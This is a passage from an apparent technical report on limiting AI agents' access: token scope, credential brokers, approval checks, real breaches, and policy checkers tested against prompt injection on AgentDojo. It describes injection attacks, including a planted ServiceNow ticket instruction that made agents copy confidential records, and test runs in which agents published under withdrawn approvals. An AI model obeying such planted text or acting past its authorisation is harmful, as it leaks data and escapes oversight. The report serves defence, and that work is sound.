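At 1 MB/s, an attacker with a 15-minute token could copy 900 MB. The supplier table is only 100 MB, so the attacker could copy all of it in 100 seconds, with more than 13 minutes left on the token. Shortening the token's lifetime reduces the loss only if the new lifetime is below 100 seconds, and even a 10-second token would expose 5,000 suppliers.

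| Token for the supplier database | Data in scope | Most that can leave at 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Whole table, 15 minutes | 100 MB | 100 MB |
| Whole table, 60 seconds | 100 MB | 60 MB |
| Whole table, 10 seconds | 100 MB | 10 MB |
| Any 1,000 records, 15 minutes | 2 MB | 2 MB |
| One record, 15 minutes | 2 kB | 2 kB |

A cap of 1,000 records limits data theft here far more than a shorter token lifetime does. It would suit an agent that may need any supplier's record but never needs many of them. Limiting the agent to one record per second has a similar effect, because a 15-minute token could then yield at most 900 records, or 1.8 MB.

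The formula applies to a single token. If the agent can get another whenever one runs out, *T* becomes how long the attacker stays in control. A cap that resets with each token also fails, since 50 tokens of 1,000 records each cover the whole table. The count has to carry over from one token to the next, for example as a daily total for each agent. In their review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues identify two main unresolved gaps: enforcing decisions while the agent runs, and aggregation bounds, which limit what many separately permitted calls add up to.

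### Stolen tokens and hijacked agents

If a 15-minute token ends up in a log file and an attacker reads the file an hour later, the token has already expired. A static API key, a fixed string that a program sends with every request, would work until somebody replaced it. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an antipattern for agents because they usually last a long time, are awkward to replace and don't identify who is using them. Expiry helps much less against a thief who copies the token as it is issued, since 100 seconds is enough time to use it.

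Binding the token to its holder protects against that faster thief. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449), by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes a method in which the harness holds a private key and the authorisation server ties the token to the matching public key. With every request, the harness signs a short proof that includes the time, the address it is contacting and a fingerprint of the token. The database rejects a token that arrives without a valid proof. If the private key can't be copied from the harness's machine, the stolen token is unusable by itself. The signature proves which program sent the request, but it doesn't cover the request's body, so the token's scope still has to limit which supplier the program can query.

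Fett and colleagues say their method does not stop an attacker whose code runs inside the legitimate program and can use its key. They had malicious scripts in web pages in mind, but an attacker who hijacks an agent has much the same advantage, because the harness signs whatever query the model produces. When the token expires, the harness can request another, and the authorisation server will issue one unless it has a reason to refuse, for example that the agent has finished the invoice. The server can use that reason only if something other than the agent tracks when the invoice is finished.

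Refresh tokens can undo the benefit of short access-token lifetimes. A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that a program uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. If the harness keeps one next to its 15-minute access token, a thief who copies both can keep getting new access tokens until somebody revokes the refresh token. Binding the refresh token to the harness's key would prevent this.

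Jones and colleagues don't expect servers to issue refresh tokens when a program trades one temporary token for another, unless work must continue after the user has left. Agents often need to do this, but instead of using a refresh token, the harness can prove its identity each time it needs a new token, so it never has to store a long-lived credential.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

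Kasselman and colleagues say the model must not have access to any of these credentials, including the short-lived ones. A broker is a separate program that holds credentials and attaches them to requests. The accounts agent would ask the broker for supplier 4,172's record, and the broker would check the request, add the token, send the query and return the result. The coding assistant that sent production passwords to an outside AI service could not have done so if the passwords had been stored only in a broker instead of in the settings files.

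Subramanian and Sengupta propose a broker of this kind, which they call a credential wallet. It runs as a separate process and accepts only requests in a fixed format. It also gives the same message for every refusal, so an attacker can't work out its rules by trial and error. They acknowledge that the wallet reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of a leaked credential.

A hijacked agent can still use a credential it can't see. If the broker lets the accounts agent read the whole table, the attacker can have the agent request every supplier's bank details without obtaining a token. Because all the agent's requests pass through the broker, the broker is a convenient place to keep the daily count of records. It also becomes a more valuable target than any single agent, especially if it holds static keys for older services that accept nothing else.

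### Standards for agents in late 2026

Token exchange and holder-bound tokens are published standards, but the IETF hasn't finished its rules for combining them in agents. Its working group on workload identity, the field that covers SPIFFE, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a renamed version. According to the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page, several of the group's underlying specifications were also still drafts in mid-2026. McGuinness (2026) adds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that different kinds of token have no consistent way to record that an agent is acting for a person. A database could therefore receive the clerk's name and the agent's in a form it can't process.

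Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its July 2026 revision describes short-lived tokens that each work with only one tool server, but authorisation in MCP is optional, according to WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* says the revision fixes real weaknesses in how programs authenticate to those servers, but leaves companies that deploy agents to handle agent identity, permission for each request, delegation and audit. An extension that the MCP project now describes as stable lets companies centrally manage employees' access to these servers.

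Sources differ on how much is missing. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by a co-author of the Kasselman draft, argues that the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap, because OAuth, SPIFFE and other standards already work at very large scale. Otsuka and colleagues think the gaps are structural. They point out that no deployed standard verifies a chain of agents in which each passes part of its authority to the next. The first view fits the accounts agent, which works for one company and queries one database, but the second becomes more persuasive when agents from several companies share a task.

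Many companies haven't adopted the parts of just-in-time access that already exist. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. If five agents send the database the same key, the database can't give any one of them narrower access than the others.

### Asking a person first

Some legitimate tasks need more than the policy allows. If the accounts agent's fraud check reads all 50,000 records, a cap of 1,000 will stop it. The authorisation server can then refuse the request or ask an employee to approve it through a phone notification.

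Kasselman and colleagues count a click on "allow" in the agent's own window as authorisation only if it leads to a grant from the authorisation server, which makes the final decision. Otherwise the same software could both ask for access and report that someone had approved it. They concede that the phone-based method suits requests made at the start of a task better than those that come up halfway through. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the MCP revision clarifies how an agent asks for extra privileges as a task develops.

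People can't check everything an agent does. Otsuka and colleagues say that this method of approval won't keep up with autonomous agents. An employee who spent 30 seconds on each of 200 invoices a day would spend 100 minutes on approvals, and would probably read the last invoice less carefully than the first. It makes more sense to reserve approval for unusual requests, such as the fraud check.

The employee also depends on what the screen shows. If the model writes the explanation, an attacker who has hijacked the agent can make it convincing. A safer screen would take its facts from the request itself, including the number of records and the length of access. Even then, the employee approves access without seeing what the agent will do with the data. If the fraud check is genuine but an attacker has already hijacked the agent, approval gives the attacker the whole table.

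### Approvals that no longer hold

An approval that was sound when given can be wrong by the time the agent acts. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories (vendors' notices about flaws they have fixed) for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the product did. In one case, a user approved a command and the product ran it with arguments that the display had hidden. In the other five, the product still relied on an approval after something relevant had changed. For example, a user approved a script, the script's contents changed, and the product ran the new version under the old approval. Santos-Grueiro selected advisories that fitted this pattern, and 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so the sample can't show how common the problem is across agents.

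Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorisation, which checks the approval at the last moment when a service can still withhold the action. The check and the action form one indivisible step, so nothing can change between them. The approval must still be in force and cover exactly this action. The facts it relied on must be unchanged, any earlier steps it depended on must be complete, and the task must not have been cancelled.

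A single approval has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose a manager approves an edit to version 7 of a supplier's record, and someone else's change then turns the record into version 8. A second manager approves the edit to version 8 but later withdraws that approval. If a service checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version, the first manager's approval will pass one check and the second manager's will pass the other. The service will then make the edit, even though no live approval covers version 8.

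Santos-Grueiro tested the method with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that had to fix old bugs in a real software library, test the fix and publish it. In some runs, the release service withdrew permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval, without telling the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were each tested in four such runs with a service that checked only the state of the code, and all 12 unauthorised releases went through. When the service also checked the approval at the moment of publication, no unauthorised release went through, and the 12 releases with a valid approval still succeeded. After a refusal, the agents followed their instructions and published to a separately approved staging area in 11 of 12 runs, and stopped in the other.

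The 12-to-0 result is unsurprising, because a service that doesn't check an approval can't detect that it is gone. The agents' behaviour is more informative. In the silent runs with protection, none of the three models used the available command to check the approval's status before first trying to publish.

Another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments tested whether it helps to tell the agent about the change. Each model did 36 runs for each way of learning about it, and the prompt said that the agent could act only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. On a service without the final check, these were the numbers of runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorised action:

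| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

A timely notice worked very well for both models, but the status tool helped only if the agent used it, and the approval can lapse after the agent's last check. These agents were also cooperative, and an attacker who has hijacked one could tell it to ignore the notice.

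The final check adds little delay. Compared with a simpler authorisation check, Santos-Grueiro's system added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial decision on typical requests, and less than 1 millisecond on average to a full request lasting about 50 milliseconds. The check is more disruptive when several agents try to change the same record. When 16 workers tried at once, one succeeded and changed the version number, which invalidated the other 15 workers' approvals.

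When one service keeps the approvals and another keeps the data, a compromise is to have the approval service issue a single-use reservation for the exact action, which the database uses up as it makes the change. If someone withdraws the approval between those two steps, the reservation can remain valid until it expires, so it needs a short lifetime for the same reason a token does.

Santos-Grueiro's guarantee doesn't cover information already disclosed. Withdrawing an approval can block the next read but can't recall a record the database has already returned. The mail service could still run its own check before sending the agent's reply. That check would stop the email if the company had withdrawn permission to send it, or if someone had approved an exact text and the agent had changed it. The accounts agent, however, has permission to reply to the supplier in any wording. If a hijacked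 agent puts stolen data in that reply, the check passes because the permission is still valid and the recipient is correct.

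## What have breaches shown about broad and long-lived access?

In August 2025, attackers copied data from companies that had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for company websites, to their customer records. The attackers used stolen OAuth tokens, so they didn't need to hijack the agent. Salesloft held these tokens for its customers, and many gave access to the customer's account at Salesforce, whose software stores sales and support records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

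### The Drift tokens

A Mandiant investigation, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept code, between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that attackers stole data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August. The attackers exported large volumes of records and searched them for passwords and keys to other services. Google's investigators think finding these credentials was their main aim. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the Drift tokens on 20 August.

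One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, used Drift so that visitors to its website could get in touch. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed what the attackers did in its Salesforce account:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | The attackers log in with the stolen credential and list the types of record in the account |
| 13 August, 19:33 | They look up how support cases are stored and run a first broad query |
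| 14 August | They count accounts, contacts and users, and look up the limits on queries |
| 16 August, 19:28 | They count the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 | They start a bulk export of the cases |
| 17 August, 11:15:18 | The export finishes |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | They delete the export job to hide it |
| 20 August | Salesloft cuts Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

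The export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. It contained the text of support cases, where customers sometimes paste passwords or keys. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

A shorter token lifetime would not have been enough to protect Cloudflare. The export took less than four minutes, so it would have finished before even a 15-minute token expired, and the thieves had also taken refresh tokens from Salesloft, which could be used to get new access tokens. The breadth of the access mattered more. A chat tool for website visitors has no obvious need to export every support case, and a credential that didn't cover those cases would have prevented this theft. A daily cap of 1,000 cases would have reduced the loss to at most 9,000 between the attackers' first login and the day Salesloft cut them off.

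Some tokens in the same breach had a narrower scope. Larsen and colleagues found that on 9 August the attackers used tokens for Drift's email feature to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Each token worked only for accounts that a customer had specifically connected to Drift, so the attackers couldn't use it to read email in the customer's other accounts.

Zscaler, a security company, lost data through a token it no longer needed. It had stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, but planned to keep the token live until the end of August to check that nothing still depended on it. According to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, the attackers took customers' contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases. Zscaler received its first alert a week after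 the thefts ended. SpyCloud's *Security incident involving a third-party application* describes SpyCloud as a former Drift customer too. Its token still connected Drift to Salesforce until SpyCloud disconnected it after the attack.

Just-in-time access would have made the biggest difference to these two companies. If they had revoked the tokens when they stopped using Drift, the thieves could not have used them in August.

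### A blocked attack

Okta was also a Drift customer, and the attackers tried its token. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the company had set its Salesforce account to accept connections only from approved network addresses. The attackers connected from an unapproved address, so Salesforce rejected the token even though it was still valid.

This control limits where a token works without changing its scope or lifetime. Okta points out that binding the token to its holder's private key would also have stopped the thieves from reusing it. Either measure could fail against an attacker who can run queries from the supplier's own servers, and these attackers had already broken into Drift's servers. Okta's chief security officer told CyberScoop that the attackers seemed to be running one automated script against every customer and didn't persist when it failed.

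Okta sells identity products, so it has a commercial interest in this story, but it acknowledges that restricting access by address took considerable work and that many online services don't offer the option. In *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), Okta says the same controls protected it again that October, when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier with access to customers' Salesforce accounts. That attack exposed more than 200 organisations.

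Companies rarely publish accounts of breaches they prevented, because without a loss they usually have nothing to disclose and may not know that anyone tried. Even victims often keep quiet. CyberScoop counted nearly 40 companies that had publicly said the Drift attack affected them, out of more than 700 targets. Nobody outside the investigation knows how many of the others had narrow tokens, expired tokens or IP address limits. The known cases can therefore show how broad or forgotten access led to a loss, but not how often least privilege or just-in-time access prevents one.

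### Klue and Vercel

Thieves used the same method in June 2026 against Klue, a market-intelligence service that connects to its customers' sales software. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) describes how an attacker used a GitHub access token on 11 June to add code to the part of Klue's system that handles these connections. The code collected customers' access and refresh tokens. Huntress (2026), a security company and one of the victims, believes the attacker got in with a "long-disused but still active credential", which Klue had created for a prototype it later abandoned.

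Salesforce warned Klue on 12 June, and Klue disabled the stolen GitHub token and replaced customers' credentials that morning. The attacker so had about a day, compared with more than a week in the Drift attack, but still took data. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) lists more than a dozen organisations that confirmed they were affected, including the password manager LastPass.

Huntress examined the data that the attacker later published and found that many of the files held only system logs or dates. It concluded that the attacker had exported everything the token could read without checking whether it was worth having. If thieves copy whatever they can reach, how much a victim loses depends on the token's scope. Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales notes, but no passwords or data from its security products.

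Klue could have blocked this way in by giving the prototype's credential an expiry date. CrowdStrike could not determine how the attacker got the GitHub token, and another token might have leaked the same way. Klue has since banned tokens of that type and moved to credentials that expire automatically.

A breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, began with an AI tool. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but one Vercel employee used Context.ai's AI office suite. According to Trend Micro (2026), attackers first compromised Context.ai in February 2026 with password-stealing malware and had access for about two months. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), Context.ai said the attackers appear to have used a stolen OAuth token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

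Vercel (2026) reported that the attackers took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. They then read environment variables belonging to a limited number of customers. An environment variable is a setting that a program reads when it runs, and it often holds a password or a key to another service.

Vercel's customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading its value back. The attackers obtained variables without that mark. Vercel had encrypted these too, but its systems could decrypt them for an authorised user, and the attackers had gained that level of access. Secrets stayed readable by default until a customer chose to protect them, which is the reverse of what Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults.

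A narrower permission for Context.ai might have stopped the attack before it reached Vercel's systems. Shorter token lifetimes would probably have helped less, because an intruder who stays in a supplier's systems for two months can collect new tokens as the old ones expire.

### Agents with more access than the task needed

Excess access can cause a leak even if nobody steals a credential. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni demonstrated this in late 2025 with Now Assist, a set of AI agents from ServiceNow, which makes software for handling support tickets.

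Costello created a user who could submit tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. This user submitted a ticket with instructions planted in its description. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent followed the instructions and recruited a second agent that could read and edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email data out and to give an attacker's account an administrator role.

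The attack worked because the agents used the administrator's permissions and could call on one another. By default, ServiceNow put all the agents in one chat channel into the same team and made them discoverable to one another. The agent that categorised tickets could therefore reach much more than its job suggested. Parisel's graph of connected agents is meant to reveal this problem. The rule David C recommends would have stopped the theft by limiting the agents to the permissions of the ticket's author, who wasn't allowed to read the confidential ticket. Just-in-time access would not have helped, because the administrator had started a genuine task and the access was active.

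ServiceNow told Costello the agents were behaving as intended. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that the company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Costello recommends requiring human approval for any powerful action and splitting agents into teams that can each do only one task. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour. The test used a system Costello had set up, and no real victims are known.

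TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that leaked production passwords without any attacker involved. An engineer had asked it to review some software changes, for which it needed one access token. The project kept that token in a file with production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a data analysis service. The assistant sent the whole file in each of the 10 sessions over three weeks. When the file was missing, it read the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords.

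Storing the one token separately would have kept the other passwords out of those sessions. Short-lived credentials would also have limited the harm, because those sent in the first week would have expired by the third. The only source for the case is NordLayer, whose monitoring product detected it.

NordLayer also found an employee who had got round a restriction on an agent. The company's official connection prevented the agent from reading internal documents, so the employee asked whether a new API token would give it access, and it did. Restricting an agent's own credential may not limit what the agent can reach if staff can give it another one.

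### How common are these conditions?

1Password, a password manager company, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 40% of developers gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets, so agents kept that access after their tasks ended. About a quarter of developers wrote credentials directly into scripts or configuration files. At around four in ten organisations, agents could reach data nobody had approved for them.

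In a 1Password survey, 33% of developers who used agents said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to excess privileges. The question covered all "non-human identities", which include ordinary programs' accounts as well as agents. Several respondents may work for the same company, so the figure doesn't show what share of companies were affected. 1Password sells tools for managing access and is building a credential broker, which gives it a reason to emphasise the problem.

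Expiring credentials also carry risk. One respondent said an agent at a mid-sized company caused a major outage by repeatedly trying to use an expired credential. The cause took a long time to find because the company kept almost no logs for non-human accounts. Without reliable renewal and logging, staff will have a good reason to go back to permanent keys.

In an independent scan of about 5.6 million public software projects on the hosting service GitLab, the researcher Luke Marshall found 17,430 credentials that still worked, or about three for every 1,000 projects, according to the NHI Management Group. Some had been public since 2009. TechRadar's *Security researcher uncovers 17,000 secrets in public GitLab repositories* reports a similar rate on Bitbucket, a competing service, where 2.6 million projects contained more than 6,200 such credentials. Because Marshall's scan checked whether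 each credential worked, it is better evidence of long-lived access than a survey answer. But it covers all software rather than AI agents in particular, and it doesn't measure how much each credential could reach.

Some evidence suggests that AI tools are adding to the number of exposed credentials. The security firm GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million secrets exposed in public GitHub code during 2025, 34% more than the year before. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) summarises GitGuardian's finding that code changes written with AI help leaked secrets at twice the rate of changes written by people alone. The comparison doesn't prove that AI tools caused the difference, since developers who use them may also work faster or on projects that need more keys. Radware's *The New .env* reports hundreds of public projects where developers had left working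 credentials in their coding agents' instruction files.

### How quickly do thieves use stolen credentials?

Attackers can start using a stolen credential within about a day. On 16 October 2026, they broke into the OpenCode Console, where users of a coding tool store the API keys they use to pay for AI models. The breach may have exposed keys belonging to 1.4% of users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). OpenCode notified the affected users on 17 October. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that some users found unauthorized charges ranging from several hundred dollars to more than $1,000. It also quotes a security executive who says that some charges came before OpenCode disclosed the breach.

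The market for stolen AI access tokens seems to be growing. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that attackers have been collecting them to run models at someone else's expense.

Owners react much more slowly. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, cites Verizon's 2025 finding that the median time to deal with a secret leaked in a public project was 94 days. A credential that expired automatically after one day would stop working long before then, whether or not anyone had noticed the leak. A one-day expiry would not reliably have protected OpenCode's users, because the thieves may have used their keys within hours. The executive quoted by Global Security Mag recommends a separate key for each project and a spending cap set by the AI provider, which would limit the loss however quickly a thief acts.

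## Do permission policies stop a hijacked agent in tests?

Researchers can measure how often an access control works, which breach reports can't show, by running the same attack on the same agent with and without the control. Several have tested policy checkers this way. These are programs that compare each tool call with a list of what the agent may do.

### Between the model and its tools

A policy checker sits between the model and the harness that runs its tool calls. When the accounts agent's model produces a call, the checker compares the tool's name and arguments with the policy, then either forwards the call or returns a refusal. The checker doesn't interpret the invoice, so the wording of a planted instruction can't affect this comparison. It always gives the same answer for the same call and policy, whereas a model may refuse an instruction on one run and follow it on the next.

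A permission checker governs only the calls that pass through it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a checker that runs on a separate machine, out of the agent's reach. Kodathala tested it with two agent products whose own tools for files, web pages and system commands were still switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action, so the checker never received a call. A thief with a stolen credential would also bypass the checker.

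### How Progent decides

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a checker that several later studies use for comparison. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it under certain conditions, and sets what happens when the checker refuses a call. For an invoice from supplier 4,172, one rule might be:

```
allow send_email
when { to == "billing@supplier4172.example" }
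fallback return "Reply only to the supplier who sent this invoice."
```

When the model calls a tool, Progent first checks the rules that forbid calls to that tool and refuses the call if one matches. It then checks the rules that allow calls and refuses if none matches, the default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. A refusal can stop the agent, involve the user, or return a message to the model. Shi and colleagues mostly returned a message, so that the agent could continue its legitimate task.

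If a second rule allowed database queries only for record 4,172, the checker would refuse a query for any other supplier. It would also refuse an email to any address except the one in the rule.

Progent uses a language model to write the rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent opens any outside content. Like Noyan's classifier, the model predicts permissions from the text of the task, but it can also restrict the values in each tool call. Shi and colleagues assume that the request is honest, so for the accounts agent, the company would have to write the request itself instead of using the supplier's email.

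Many requests don't contain enough detail for a complete policy. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent opens the email and finds a new task, which is to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs permissions that nobody could have predicted from the user's request.

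The policy-writing model can therefore propose a new policy during the task. Progent compares the old policy *P* with the new policy *P′* using an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If *A*(*P*) is the set of every call that *P* allows, the solver tests whether

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

When the model proposes a new policy, a solver checks whether it adds permissions. If it adds none, the policy takes effect at once. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model can limit the Slack rule to that one recipient. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. If a planted instruction tricks the model into adding permission to email a stranger, the solver will classify the change as an expansion.

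Progent guarantees that an agent's permissions never grow without approval, but that approval may offer little protection, because whoever deploys Progent can set it to accept every expansion. They can also have it reject every expansion, treat some tools differently, or ask a person.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most of these studies use a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built to test agents against prompt injection. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has a list of user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and a list of attackers' goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. The benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same setting:

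| Setting | User tasks | Attackers' goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each case, the attacker's text is in something the agent will read during the task, such as an email or a web page. AgentDojo has three measures:

- Benign utility, which later papers call clean utility, is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
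- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

A defence needs to score well on both utility and security, since an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. Ordinary code scores the agent by inspecting its answer and the state of the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

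They also tested a very simple form of least privilege. Before reading anything untrusted, the model chose the tools the task needed, and the harness removed the others. Attack success against GPT-4o fell to 7.5%. The method worked well because many tasks only required reading data, while the attacks needed to send or change something. In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools for the task were enough to carry out the attack. The accounts agent has this problem, so Progent's conditions on values are more useful for it.

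### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and as the model that writes the policies. They measured these attack success rates on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No checker | 39.9% |
| First policy kept throughout the task | 2.5% |
| Policy updated, every expansion accepted | 1.0% |
| Policy updated, a person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

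Utility stayed close to that of the undefended agent. The first policy accounted for most of the improvement, because many requests make clear which actions they need. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review. The 0% result assumes a careful reviewer who never allows payments to just anyone and always rejects a malicious address.

Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench, another set of tests. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

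Later models resist these attacks better, but Progent still cut attack success on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.

These scores are limited evidence about data theft, because Shi and colleagues let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools on every AgentDojo task. The improvement therefore came mainly from blocking actions such as payments and messages, and the scores don't measure how far Progent would reduce the data a hijacked agent can collect.

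### Rules about combinations of actions

Noyan suggested enforcing banned combinations while an agent works, but didn't test the idea. Muruaga (2026) tests it in *Bounded Agents*, using a checker that records the kinds of action an agent has taken during a session. If the agent has read confidential data, the checker can block it from sending anything outside, even if the agent has permission for each action separately. Other rules cover longer sequences, such as moving data to a new place before sending it. The checker also compares each action with a task description that the user or company has set in advance.

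Muruaga's main test doesn't depend on whether an injection fools the model. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserts the attacker's call directly, as if the model had made it. Muruaga ran 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo with Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Type of attack | No checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out data or money | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
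| Deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing things, such as a scheduled payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks succeeded despite the checker. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same broad kind of action as the user, such as writing to a calendar. The other four succeeded because Muruaga's list of banned combinations lacked a rule to block them. On 544 data-theft cases from another benchmark, InjecAgent, the checker blocked every attack when the list was complete, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair from it.

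The checker also stopped some legitimate work. In a separate test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 under attack, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the checker refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person giving those approvals. The checker added little delay, since 99% of decisions took 0.24 milliseconds or less on an otherwise idle laptop processor.

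Muruaga also compared the checker with Progent. Neither system let any attack succeed, and the agents completed similar shares of their tasks:

| Setting | Progent | Muruaga's checker, with simulated approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Office suite | 88.5% | 86.7% |

Muruaga tested an older version of Progent, which didn't have the solver, with hand-written policies. The comparison therefore shows that both checkers can enforce good rules, but it doesn't show that a language model will write good rules for Progent.

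Like Noyan's banned combinations, these rules would do little to protect the accounts agent, because Muruaga lets a task's description override a ban on combining two actions if the task needs both. Muruaga also relies on other controls to check the values inside a permitted call.

### Whose text influenced the action?

A rule can also depend on who wrote the text that the agent has read. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, propose allowing an action only if everyone who influenced it has permission to take that action. If *X* is the set of people whose text has influenced the agent, the permitted actions are

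Permitted(*X*) = {*a* : every person in *X* may do *a*}.

Adding someone to *X* can remove permissions but never add any. David C's rule for a single untrusted author is a simple case of this rule.

Suppose the accounts agent also had a tool for changing suppliers' bank details. Once the agent reads a supplier's invoice, that supplier is in *X*. Suppliers have no permission to edit the company's records, so the checker refuses any change without needing to detect whether the invoice contains an injection.

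The same rule would block a legitimate change that an employee requested if the agent had already read the invoice. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest planning the order of work to avoid this. The agent could make the employee's change before reading the invoice, or a separate process could read the invoice in isolation. If a single action needs information from two people and one of them lacks permission, no order will work.

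Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their rule blocks every action that someone in *X* isn't allowed to take, if five conditions hold. The hardest condition to meet is probably having a complete record of who influenced the agent. If an employee copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only the employee as its author, the attacker is missing from *X*.

*Conflux* reports no attack success rate to compare with Progent's. Its AgentDojo runs involved only reading, so they didn't test whether the rule blocks harmful actions. The proof doesn't cover exfiltration either. Separate rules about who may see what govern messages, and permission to take an action doesn't make its recipient or contents safe. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an email that sends stolen data to a dishonest supplier.

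### When the model already resists

By July 2026, some models could resist AgentDojo's standard attack without a checker. Kodathala tested Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each on 20 pairs of banking tasks and attacks, and no attack succeeded against either model. Adding a checker that allowed payments only to known payees therefore couldn't reduce the number of successful attacks, but it cut clean utility from 100% to 80% for both models because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

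One blocked payment lowered the clean score by 20 percentage points, so that score must have come from only about five tasks. The share of tasks blocked at a real company could be much higher or lower, depending on how often it pays someone new.

The checker blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including two password changes. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's whole goal, which may be why models that make such calls can still have an attack success rate of zero. Claude Fable 5 completed none of its legitimate tasks under attack, with or without the checker, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work would have succeeded.

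Resistance to one attack is also a poor predictor of resistance to others. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight scenarios based on a study in which researchers attacked live agents. Each model tried each scenario five times and failed it if it attempted the dangerous action even once. Claude Fable 5 refused in all eight scenarios, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused in only four. In another test, DeepSeek V4 Pro ignored a planted instruction in a text of about 500 tokens but followed it in each of three longer texts.

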